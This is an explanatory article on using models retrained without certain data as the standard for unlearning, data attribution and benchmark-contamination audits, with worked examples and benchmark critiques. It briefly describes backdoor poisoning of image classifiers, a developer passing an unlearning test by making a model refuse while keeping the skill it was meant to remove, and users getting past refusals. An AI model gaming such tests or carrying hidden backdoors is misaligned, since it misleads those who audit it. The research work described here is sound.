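# Retraining without the data as the reference standard for unlearning, data attribution and contamination audits

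## What it means to compare a model with one trained without certain data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by fitting the function to a collection of examples. People who build or study models often want to know how a model would have turned out without some of those examples, such as one customer's records, a set of virology papers, or the answers to a test later used to grade the model. The most direct way to find out is to delete those examples and train again from the beginning. The retrained model has become the reference for judging several quite different tools.

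Machine unlearning methods alter a finished model to remove the effect of some of its training data. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to something the model does. Influence functions, the best-known attribution method, do this with calculus. Contamination audits check whether a benchmark's (a standard test's) questions leaked into the training data and inflated the score. Retraining a model without the data is usually too expensive, which is why these tools exist. Researchers disagree about whether the retrained model is the right standard, partly because "trained without the data" can mean several things until someone specifies a number of details.

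### Training as a random procedure

Neural network training involves chance. The weights start at random values, and the procedure adjusts them after each small batch of examples, taken in shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Training on a dataset D with seed s returns a model A(D, s), where A stands for everything else about the training run, such as the architecture and the size of each update. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the trained model as a random variable. The dataset determines a probability distribution over possible models, and each run draws one model from it. Paired runs share the same seed and settings and differ only in the data under study.

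The forget set is the group of examples to leave out, and the retain set is all the others. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls the model trained on everything the original model. An unlearning algorithm starts from the original model and is meant to produce, with less compute than retraining, a model close to one trained only on the retain set. Formal definitions of "close" compare the distributions of models that the two methods produce across random seeds.

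Comparing two models also requires a quantity to measure on each. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses a measurement function, a rule that turns a trained model into one number, such as its loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) on a single test example or its score on a benchmark. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the measurement on the model retrained without it, minus the measurement on the original model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define it this way with loss as the measurement, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same effect can have opposite signs in different papers. Measuring the effect of each of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, or more when averaging over seeds.

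*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) distinguishes the leave-one-out effect, which concerns how one example changed the model, from leave-one-out cross-validation. Cross-validation also drops examples one at a time, but it averages the errors on the dropped examples to estimate how well a model predicts new data.

A retrained model may still handle the forget set well. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on that picture can memorise the label, while a model that never saw it would not call the cat a chair. If the omitted picture is instead an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the retrained model will probably still recognise it because it has learned from other cats. The comparison therefore isolates only what training on those particular examples added.

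### Three points and a line

Take three data points, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6), and let the model be a straight line through the origin, y = bx. Training means choosing the slope b that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The solution is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

b = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14, about 1.64.

Now put the third point in the forget set and refit on the other two:

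b = (1 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 1.

If we measure the slope, the leave-one-out effect of (3,6) is 1 − 23/14 = −9/14, or about −0.64. If we instead measure the squared error at a test point (4,4), the same deletion and the same two models give an effect of −6.61, because the original line predicts 6.57 there and the refitted line predicts exactly 4.

Deleting either of the other points instead raises the slope, to 1.9 without (2,2) and to 1.69 without (1,1). If the third point had been (3,3), deleting it would not have changed the slope, since the line through the remaining two would still pass through it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) uses points on a perfect line to illustrate a problem for audits. Two different datasets can produce the same model, so nobody can tell from the weights alone which of them the trainer used.

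Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the study of influence to statisticians who worried about outliers in linear regression, where one bad point can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to the fit. Cook called refitting with the point deleted "a natural first step". For n points, the results of all n deletions can be calculated from the original regression, without n more fits. Notes from Dalhousie University give a version in which the correction depends on the point's residual (its distance from the fitted line) divided by one minus its leverage (the pull its position gives it). For (3,6), the residual is 15/14 and the leverage is 9/14, which gives 15/14 ÷ 5/14 = 3. Multiplying this by x over the sum of squared x values, 3/14, gives a correction of 9/14. Subtracting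 that from the original slope of 23/14 gives 1, exactly the slope obtained by refitting without the point.

Cook tried the measure on a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 was furthest from the fitted model, relative to its expected error, but removing it changed the estimates little. Removing 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, changed them most, and the usual checks for outliers would have missed that year.

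### What neural networks lose

The line has a unique best fit because its squared error, plotted against the slope, is a parabola with one lowest point. Any sensible procedure reaches that point from any start, so the seed doesn't affect the result. A formula gives the answer directly, and refitting takes almost no computation.

A neural network's loss has many minima, and training often stops before it reaches one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that the standard derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reaches it. No formula gives a neural network's weights directly from the data, so retraining without some of the data means repeating the whole run.

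Even with the three points, stopping training early makes the leave-one-out effect depend on arbitrary choices of where to start and when to stop. Suppose we use gradient descent, the basic method behind neural network training, which here starts from some slope b and repeatedly adds to it 0.05 times the sum of x(y − bx). After three updates from a starting slope of 0, the full data give a slope of 1.60 and the retain set gives 0.58, an effect of −1.02. From a starting slope of 2, the results are 1.65 and 1.42, an effect of −0.23. Training to the true minimum gives an effect of −0.64 from either start.

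Anyone can work out what the refitted line predicts at x = 3, but Liu points out that people often cannot say in advance how a retrained language model would behave. Liu asks what such a model should take Joe Biden to be, if not a politician.

### What has to be settled first

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the influence of an example is defined only once one specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the example, and the training process that follows. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images, chosen because, like the line, it has a single best solution and so permits accurate answers. The ranking of which examples mattered differed depending on whether they were deleted or given extra weight, even though both calculations were exact. Measuring the model's raw score instead of the loss also changed the ranking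 significantly. The ranking based on a single update step was nearly uncorrelated with the one based on calculating where full re-optimisation would lead. So two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong.

Retraining a language model without certain data requires deciding what to put in its place. Ilyas and Engstrom give a removed example a weight of zero, so it keeps its slot in the batch but adds nothing to the update. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead added data, training standard models and "perturbed" ones with extra passages inserted between documents. They trimmed each altered sequence back to its original length, so the standard model trained on a little ordinary web text where the perturbed one trained on the insertion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) works with single tokens (words or pieces of words) and tests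 two options. One stops the model from learning to predict the unwanted tokens but leaves them visible as context, while the other also blanks them out so that the model can't use them as context.

Removing data also requires a decision about how long to train. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training text, removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main training stage. It then trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, repeating some text, to match the unfiltered baseline's 550 billion tokens. Stopping after a single pass was also possible, but matching the token count is probably the fairer way to compare abilities, since a shorter run might do worse for reasons unrelated to the filter. However, the two models then differ in more than the absence of the hazardous documents.

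Developers commonly tune a model's settings on the training data, and tuning again after a deletion might pick different ones. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, prove with a small example that this can matter. The data are three readings of −0.25 and one of 4, and the model is their average, with one setting that either leaves the average alone or shrinks it to zero. Cross-validation on all four readings favours shrinking, so the model outputs 0. If the reading of 4 is deleted and the setting is kept, the model still outputs 0. If the setting is tuned again after the deletion, cross-validation favours the plain average, and the model outputs −0.25. Keeping the old setting therefore lets the deleted reading continue to affect the model. Suriyakumar and Wilson conclude that the approximate unlearning algorithms of the time failed whenever cross-validation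 had chosen the settings. That conclusion holds only if the reference is the retuned model, but any other reference seems hard to defend for a deletion request.

Modern models are also trained in several stages, so researchers have to specify which stages to repeat. *Deep Ignorance* filtered both the main stage and annealing, a shorter stage at the end, and one version used a looser filter for annealing than for the main stage. That version replaced the removed documents with other scientific documents to keep the share of science about the same. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) left the underlying language models unchanged and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, with and without the answers to particular test questions. This takes far less compute than full retraining, and the comparison is reasonable there because Singh had invented the questions and assigned their answers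 privately. The underlying models scored about 25 percent on them, which is what guessing among four options would give.

When a model's own behaviour determines what data it receives next, removing one experience can change all the later ones, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) observes. Replaying the rest of the old record therefore answers a different question from letting the model collect new data after the removal.

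The word "counterfactual" appears throughout the literature, but it may suggest more than the comparison shows. *GUDA* (2026), a method for tracing generated images back to groups of training images, deliberately uses the word in a narrow sense, to mean a comparison of models trained with and without a group. The paper makes no claim about causes in individual cases.

### Four uses of the same model

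Contamination audits fit the pattern less obviously than unlearning or attribution, because many of them try only to establish whether a model saw the test. Singh argues that interpreting the score requires knowing how much exposure changed it, and that observation alone usually cannot show this because the unexposed model is missing. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines this missing model. Its "clean" model has trained on no copies of the test questions, no paraphrases of them, and no other questions from the same source. The aim is to bring the contaminated model's score into line with the clean model's, which requires removing much more than the leaked items.

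The table applies each tool to the three-point line, with (3,6) as the forget set. For the audit, (3,6) is also the test question.

| Tool | Its task | On the three points |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Reach the retrained model | Turn the slope of 1.64 into 1.0 without a full refit |
| Data attribution | Predict the retrained model's measurement | Forecast that the slope will fall by 0.64 |
| Influence functions | Approximate the change by a derivative | Estimate a new slope of 1.41, when the true one is 1.0 |
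| Contamination audit | Infer the retrained model's score | Work out that the squared error on (3,6), now 1.15, would have been 9 |

The influence function's estimate is far off here because it extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the point's weight, and (3,6) is a third of the data and its most influential point. The effect of removing one example among millions would normally be much easier to approximate this way.

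The use of retraining as a reference came to attribution from regression statistics and to unlearning from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, though Liu notes that its drafters did not have machine learning in mind. Triantafillou and colleagues credit Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang with coining "unlearning" in 2015, for systems that could forget data and everything derived from it. In *Making AI Forget You* (2019), Ginart, Guan and colleagues considered a company that may no longer deploy models built on a particular user's data. They observed that for many standard models, only retraining from scratch removes the data completely. In the United States, Suriyakumar and Wilson cite a Federal Trade Commission action that required deleting the models and algorithms derived from users' data as well as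 the data itself.

Retraining meets such a demand because the new model does not depend on the deleted data, but it does not guarantee privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a simple attack that works even against perfect retraining, and it can be carried out with the three points. Someone who knows the two remaining points, knows that the deleted one was at x = 3, and saw the slope of 23/14 before the deletion can solve (5 + 3y)/14 = 23/14 to recover y = 6. In some cases, a deletion can also expose other people who never asked for one.

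## The view that the retrained model defines success

Some researchers define unlearning as producing a model that is indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. This requirement is called retrain equivalence. Its supporters have disagreed about what "indistinguishable" should mean, and the definitions have become stricter and more precise since 2015.

### From matching predictions to matching distributions

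In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang wanted systems to forget data in order to protect privacy, recover from attackers who had planted bad training examples, and stop showing people things they don't want to see. For example, one of their lab members kept getting news about the quiz show "Jeopardy!" on his phone after a friend searched for it on his laptop, even though he had deleted the search. They measured "completeness", the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one make the same prediction. The predictions don't have to be correct, so a mistake that both systems make doesn't lower completeness.

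Cao and Yang's method works on the three-point line. The best slope is the sum of the products xy (23) divided by the sum of the squares x² (14). Anyone who has stored those sums can subtract the third point's share, 18 and 9, and divide 5 by 5 to get the retrained slope of 1. Cao and Yang rewrote several real systems to use such sums. Their detector of malicious JavaScript took less than a second to forget a sample and over a day to retrain, with identical predictions. A spam filter that needed a different technique reached 99.4 percent completeness.

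When training was random, Cao and Yang counted unlearning as complete if the result agreed with any one of the possible retrained models. This test is loose because an algorithm that always returned the same hand-picked retrained model would pass, even though anyone who knew which model it returned could recognise its output.

Ginart and colleagues closed this gap by comparing distributions. They took up the problem after one of them received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, announcing that some participants had withdrawn their data. With the seed left to chance, let A(D) be the model trained on D, and let D₋ᵢ be the dataset without example i. A deletion operation R receives the dataset, the trained model and the index i. Deletion is exact if, for every D and i,

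R(D, A(D), i) has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

Retraining meets the definition automatically, since R can ignore the trained model and run A on D₋ᵢ. Ginart and colleagues therefore treated deletion as a question of how much computation it takes, separate from privacy. Even an algorithm that published its entire training set could support exact deletion, because after a deletion it would publish only the remaining data.

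### Epsilon and delta

Few methods for large models can achieve exact equality, so later definitions allow a small difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted theirs from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any single example can change the distribution of trained models. Let T be any set of possible models. Write P(unlearned in T) for the probability that the unlearned model belongs to T, and P(retrained in T) for the probability that the retrained model does. The (ε, δ) definition requires, for every dataset, every removed example and every T, that

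P(unlearned in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained in T) + δ

P(retrained in T) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned in T) + δ.

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The term δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, roughly the chance that this limit fails. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose T contains the models that complete a certain patient's name with the correct diagnosis, and that 1 percent of retrained models do so by luck. The probability that an unlearned model does so may then be at most about 1.105 percent plus δ. The second inequality sets a floor of about 0.905 percent if δ is zero. A method that made the correct diagnosis impossible would therefore fail, because the model would forget more than it does under retraining.

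The limit also restricts what an observer can infer. If δ is zero and an observer starts with even odds on whether a model was unlearned or retrained, inspecting the model can raise their confidence to at most 52.5 percent. Ginart and colleagues had sketched an approximate version with a limit in only one direction. They noted that some models could then appear after retraining but never after deletion, so anyone who saw one would know it had been retrained.

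Unlearned weights can be numerically close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted example. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects only its own weight, and that weight stays at exactly zero if the example is absent. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but the nonzero weight shows that the example was there. Their method corrects the weights in a single step, using the slope and curvature of the loss, and relies on random noise added during training to hide any remaining error. For least-squares problems such as the three-point line, the step gives exactly the refitted model, so ε is zero and the method needs no noise. The guarantee covers only linear models whose loss has a single minimum, so it does not apply to language models.

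In 2021, Sekhari and colleagues extended the definition to batches of deletions. In the version restated in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023), the reference is a retrained model that is then run through the unlearning algorithm with an empty list of deletions. The algorithm can therefore add noise to every model it handles without the noise counting as a difference. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) objects that the definition guards against the most knowledgeable possible attacker and can be "overkill" even in toy cases. In its example, an algorithm retrains from scratch without the deleted items for each request, but fails the definition because it uses a set other than the full training data.

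### Reserving the word

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for what they call dataset-defined deletion, in which someone specifies an exact forget set and judges the result by its similarity to a model retrained without it. They allow any reasonable measure of distance from the retrained model, whether it compares weights or behaviours. Training a model to refuse, overwriting a fact and scrambling a model's internal representations of a topic may all be useful, but in their view these methods need other names.

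Their main reason is that a request such as "forget Stephen King" doesn't specify what to remove. It might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Similarly, a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone has to settle such questions by policy. Putting every document about King in the forget set would make the request one about data, but someone would still have to decide which documents are about him. Once the forget set is a definite list of training examples, retraining without those examples settles all these questions, at least in principle.

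Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the ideal output distribution as that of the retrained model in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models. But they use "unlearning" both for methods meant to remove knowledge and for methods meant only to suppress it, and suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. The dispute over the word matters mainly if researchers use tests designed for one goal as evidence for another, and Yoon and colleagues complain that they do.

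### Why zero can be the wrong score

Many evaluations compare a model's answer with the true one and count less overlap as more forgetting. A common measure is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. *TOFU*, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, includes this true answer: "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model with no information about her could restate the question, guess "Romance", and score 0.8 by matching eight of the ten words.

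In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of overlap on two language models before and after training them on the invented authors. One model's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98 and the other's from 0.44 to 0.87. So a model that knows nothing about the authors scores about 0.4 on this test, while a model that refuses every question scores close to zero. A researcher who looks only for low scores would prefer the refusing model to one that had never encountered the authors.

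Image generators show a similar gap between passing an unlearning test and matching a retrained model. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models trained without any Van Gogh-style images for pictures in that style. Across different training seeds, the models produced a consistent but wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. Two unlearning methods scored 98 and 100 percent on the usual test, in which a classifier checks that the pictures no longer look like Van Gogh's, but their pictures had no consistent style and looked little like those of the retrained models.

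### Two benchmarks with a retrained model

The *TOFU* dataset contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors invented with the help of the language model GPT-4. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model on all 200. They fine-tuned another copy of the original model without the 2, 10 or 20 authors in the forget set, and this copy is the reference. As with Singh's invented test questions, the original model's training data can't have included this material, so they only had to repeat the fine-tuning.

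The comparison rests on a "truth ratio" for each question:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length).

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and length is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase of the right answer because training inflates the probability of the exact original wording. If the length-adjusted probabilities are 0.1 for the wrong answers and 0.5 for the right one, the ratio is 0.2. A model that hasn't learned the answer might assign 0.3 to both, for a ratio of 1.

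Maini and colleagues then run a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the two models' truth ratios for all the forget-set questions. For each model, the test plots the share of ratios that fall below each value, then finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality" and treat a high value as good unlearning. They rejected raw answer probabilities as the basis for the test because two models retrained with different seeds could differ on them.

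None of the four methods tested reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. On larger sets, some models reached high p-values but became unusable. A high p-value is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it means only that the test did not find a difference. With just 40 questions in the smallest forget set, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

Cho and colleagues accept the retrained model as the gold standard but found another problem with forget quality, which they report as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so that zero is perfect. One method improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, yet in their examples the unlearned model still reproduced the forgotten answers word for word. When they used the original wording in the truth ratio instead of a paraphrase, the score fell to −31.05. A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure, with a p-value of about 0.00001,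 but it would be a mistake to read the improvement as progress.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text: BBC news articles in one experiment and the Harry Potter books in another. They too fine-tuned one model on everything and another on the retain set alone, starting from models that had not trained on the material. They tested whether a model could continue passages from the forget set ("verbatim") and answer questions about them ("knowledge"), scoring both by overlap with the true continuation or answer. They also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a text was in its training data.

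The attack's success is summarised by a number called AUC, which is 0.5 when the attack can't tell the forget set from similar articles that no model trained on. In this set-up, a value near 0 means that the forget set looks suspiciously familiar to the model, and a value near 1 means that it looks suspiciously strange. Lee and colleagues define privacy leakage as

(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model.

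They treat anything between −5 and 5 percent as acceptable. These are some of the results for news:

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage (%) | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

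Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set to raise the loss. The resulting model scores zero on both measures of the forgotten articles, but also zero on articles it was supposed to remember. The retrained model, which never trained on the forgotten articles, scores 20.8 and 33.1 on the same two measures. Adding ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent brings the knowledge score close to the reference, but the membership attack then identifies the forget set almost perfectly, because the model's loss on those articles is abnormally high. Task vectors, which subtract a direction associated with the forget set from the weights, changed very little.

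*MUSE* is not entirely consistent about its standard. Lee and colleagues write that an ideal unlearned model should behave like the retrained one on any metric, but they ask for "no" verbatim or knowledge memorisation and give methods credit for scoring below the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues make this criticism and add that several later papers use the *TOFU* questions without its retrained model, so a refusal to answer is again counted as success.

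### Two benchmarks without one

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was designed for cases where no retrained model is available. Jin and colleagues point out that retraining is expensive, that the training data is often secret, and that a fact about a celebrity may come from so many documents that nobody could find them all. Their unlearning targets are 200 of the most famous people in the world, ranked by Wikipedia page views. An unlearning method gets the original model and a target such as "Stephen King", but no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues suggest having the model write about the person and using that text as a substitute forget set.

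The benchmark has 13,131 test questions about the targets. More than half are adversarial, using tricks such as role play to draw out what the model seems to have forgotten. Less overlap with the true answer always counts as better, and another 11,379 questions test whether related knowledge has survived. This is a demanding test of whether a model still reveals information about the targets. It can't show whether the model's answers overlap less with the truth than those of a model that never learned about the targets, because it doesn't measure how such a model would answer. Maini and colleagues had wondered what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star, and thought deletion requests would mostly concern people who appear in only a few documents.

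In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead wanted to make models less useful to people planning biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to the dangerous kind, at a cost of more than $200,000. Later papers use a version with 3,668 questions. A good method lowers accuracy on these questions while preserving it on general tests. The reasoning is that a user who gets past a model's refusals still can't extract knowledge the model lacks.

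WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. *TULIP* (2026), an unlearning method, aims for that figure on WMDP, while on *TOFU* it aims to match a model trained only on the retain set. These targets can be quite different, because a model retrained without the dangerous papers might well beat 25 percent by reasoning from ordinary biology. A method that matched that model would then look like a partial failure on WMDP. Yoon and colleagues classify both WMDP and *RWKU* as tests of suppression, which seems right and is not a criticism of either benchmark for its own purpose.

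### Skills learned from the forget set

The examples so far have been facts and passages that the model should have forgotten, and one can at least ask it about those. Training data can also teach general skills. Yoon and colleagues call an ability a "derived capability" if it plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it.

The main example is a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written by another company's model, even though that company prohibits this use of its outputs. The traces make the developer's model better at mathematics in general, and the company later demands that the developer unlearn them. If the test is whether the model can still answer the questions in the traces, the developer can pass by making it refuse those questions. The developer then keeps the general improvement, which was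 the reason for using the traces.

Retrain equivalence requires the developer to find out how good the model would have been without the traces. Suppose the original model solves 70 percent of a set of new problems and the retrained model solves 50 percent. The unlearned model should then solve about 50 percent. If it solves 70 percent, it has kept a benefit of the traces, and if it solves 20 percent, it has lost skill it learned from legitimate data. If the retrained model also solved 70 percent, the traces would have added nothing on this measure, and the unlearned model should still solve about 70 percent.

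Developers may dislike this result, since it can require them to make a product worse. Yoon and colleagues accept this, writing that deliberately preserving a skill gained from the forget set may be useful but isn't unlearning. They apply the same reasoning to poisoned training data, where the unwanted effect is a hidden behaviour instead of a skill.

The case is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often traces leave a lasting skill or how large the skill is. But it does show that questions drawn from the forget set can't determine whether the skill remains. Yoon and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include new problems that test the suspected skill, and to compare the results with the retrained model's. An ordinary test of the model's usefulness would reward the skill that the developer is supposed to remove.

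### Replies to two objections

One objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every deletion request. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, also call comparison with a retrained model the "gold standard", but say it is typically impractical for language models. Besides the expense, researchers may lack the original training data or be unable to trace a behaviour to particular examples.

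Yoon and colleagues reply that a definition can be right even if nobody has the resources to check it. Instead of retraining a frontier model, they say, researchers could repeat only the training stage that used the forget set, run the comparison on a smaller model, or use a copy saved before the model was trained on the forget set. Researchers should then explain what this proxy approximates and where it falls short. If no reasonable proxy exists, they should make a more modest claim, such as that the model no longer discloses the information.

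This answers the objection to the definition, but a practical difficulty remains when the developer can't identify the relevant training examples. Without them there is no forget set, and so no retrained model to approximate, however large the budget. Retrain equivalence then gives the developer no guidance, except that whatever they do instead shouldn't be called unlearning.

Another objection is that the retrained model may not behave as people want. It may still answer questions about the deleted material because the same information appears elsewhere in the remaining training data. If it lacks the information, it may hallucinate a plausible but false answer. Someone who asked a company to delete their records would have good reason to be unhappy with a model that now makes up false claims about them.

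Yoon and colleagues agree that an unlearned model will sometimes still give the deleted answer and sometimes guess, but they regard both as separate from unlearning. If the retained data contains the answer, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it. If deletion leaves a gap that the retrained model fills with guesses, the unlearned model should guess in the same way. Cao and Yang took this position in 2015, when they declined to count mistakes shared by the retrained and unlearned models against completeness. A company can train its model to say "I don't know" instead, but that is a policy about the model's behavior, and the company has to justify it on grounds other than unlearning.

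The reply is consistent, but it concedes that a model may match the retrained one, and so satisfy the definition, while still making false statements about the person who made the request. Yoon and colleagues are more flexible about the word "unlearning". They would accept it as a general term, with labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each label had its own standard of evidence. They would not accept a paper that claims to delete data but reports only that the model has stopped answering questions about it.

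## The view that every example of the concept must be left out

A developer who wants a model to lose a skill or a bad habit can rarely list every training example that taught it. Triantafillou and colleagues keep the retrained model as the standard for such cases, but they point out that researchers have used one name for aiming at two different retrained models. They use "untraining" for aiming at a model that never trained on the listed examples, and "unlearning" for aiming at one that never trained on any example of the behaviour. They compare this to the difference between training, which fits a finite set of examples, and learning, which carries over to new ones.

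Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for the opposite case, where someone lists the exact examples to remove, so the two proposals for restricting the term contradict each other. "Example deletion" and "concept deletion" are clearer names for the two cases.

Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S* the set of all examples in D that show the behaviour. The two aims then have different references:

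example deletion: A(D without S)

concept deletion: A(D without S*).

In both cases the algorithm receives the original model, D and S, and its output should be close in distribution to the reference, under the (ε, δ) definition or another one. An algorithm for concept deletion therefore has to generalise from S to the rest of S*. If S already contains every example of the behaviour, the two aims are the same.

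Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars. The forget set is two circles and a star. After example deletion, the model still gets the two circles right because it learned about circles from the remaining ones, but it gets the star wrong. After the concept "being a circle or a star" is deleted, it gets all circles and stars wrong.

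They class privacy requests and the removal of particular copyrighted passages as example deletion, and the removal of dangerous knowledge, artistic styles and backdoors as concept deletion. A test for one kind of deletion can mislead about the other. If a membership inference attack fails to detect the forget set, that is good evidence of example deletion, but the model may still retain everything it learned from similar examples outside the forget set.

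### Memorisation and cross-influence

How much example deletion changes a model depends on what the examples contributed. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for this. If example i has input xᵢ and label yᵢ, then

memorisation of i = P(a model trained on D predicts yᵢ for xᵢ) − P(a model trained on D without i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ).

The probabilities are taken over training runs with different seeds. If 95 percent of models trained on the cat picture labelled "chair" call it a chair, and 1 percent of models trained without it do, the picture's memorisation score is 0.94. An ordinary cat picture might score 0.01.

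Cross-influence is the same difference, measured on another example j:

cross-influence of i on j = P(a model trained on D predicts yⱼ for xⱼ) − P(a model trained on D without i predicts yⱼ for xⱼ).

Both are leave-one-out effects averaged over seeds, with the retrained model subtracted from the original instead of the other way round.

Estimating these scores directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the same 2,000 models to score every photograph, comparing the models trained on it with those that weren't. About 32 percent of the training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3.

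Triantafillou and colleagues use the two scores to distinguish three outcomes of example deletion. If the forget set has low memorisation and low cross-influence, the model hardly changes. If memorisation is high but cross-influence is low, as with the mislabelled cat, the model gets worse only on the forget set. If both are high, the model also gets worse on examples outside the forget set.

The wider loss does occur with real photographs. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, about 3 percent of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. Feldman had predicted something like this because datasets contain many rare subgroups, such as an uncommon bird species seen from an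 odd angle, and a model may have only one example to learn a subgroup from. He also argued that a learning algorithm can't tell from a single example whether it represents a subgroup that will come up again or is an oddity.

These scores describe one example at a time, so they can understate the effect of deleting a large forget set. If the training data contain two copies of the mislabelled cat, deleting either copy changes little, so both have low scores, but deleting both removes the wrong label. Triantafillou and colleagues write that example deletion should leave the model as it is if every example in the forget set has a very low memorisation score, but this doesn't follow in general, and the scores have to be calculated for the set as a whole. For the same reason, concept deletion can change the model a lot even where no single example of the concept matters.

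### Models trained with differential privacy

The gap between the two aims is especially wide under differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. For a single record, differential privacy requires the same pair of inequalities that defines successful example deletion, with the original model in place of the unlearned one. The developer can therefore meet the definition of successful deletion by leaving the model unchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no example can have a memorisation score above about 0.05.

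The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. For k records, ε becomes kε, so deleting 100 records from this model would give an ε of 10. The ratio between the two probabilities could then be as high as e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee would rule out very little.

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn a concept well. Feldman cites a classifier of handwritten digits that reached 98 percent accuracy with differential privacy, against 99.2 percent without it. Deleting one handwritten 7 from such a model should require almost no change, but deleting the concept of a 7 would mean making the model as bad at recognising 7s as one that had never trained on any. Because the model learned from thousands of 7s, the privacy guarantee gives no useful information about how to do this.

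### When developers find only some of the bad data

The best evidence that the two aims need different methods comes from work on corrupted training data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who discovers after training that someone has tampered with the data, but can identify only some of the affected examples. They tested two kinds of corruption on small image classifiers. For the first, a backdoor, they added a small patch of white pixels to some training images and gave all of those images the same label, so that the model learned to give that label to any image with the patch. For the second, confusion between two classes, they swapped the labels on half the cat images and half the dog images.

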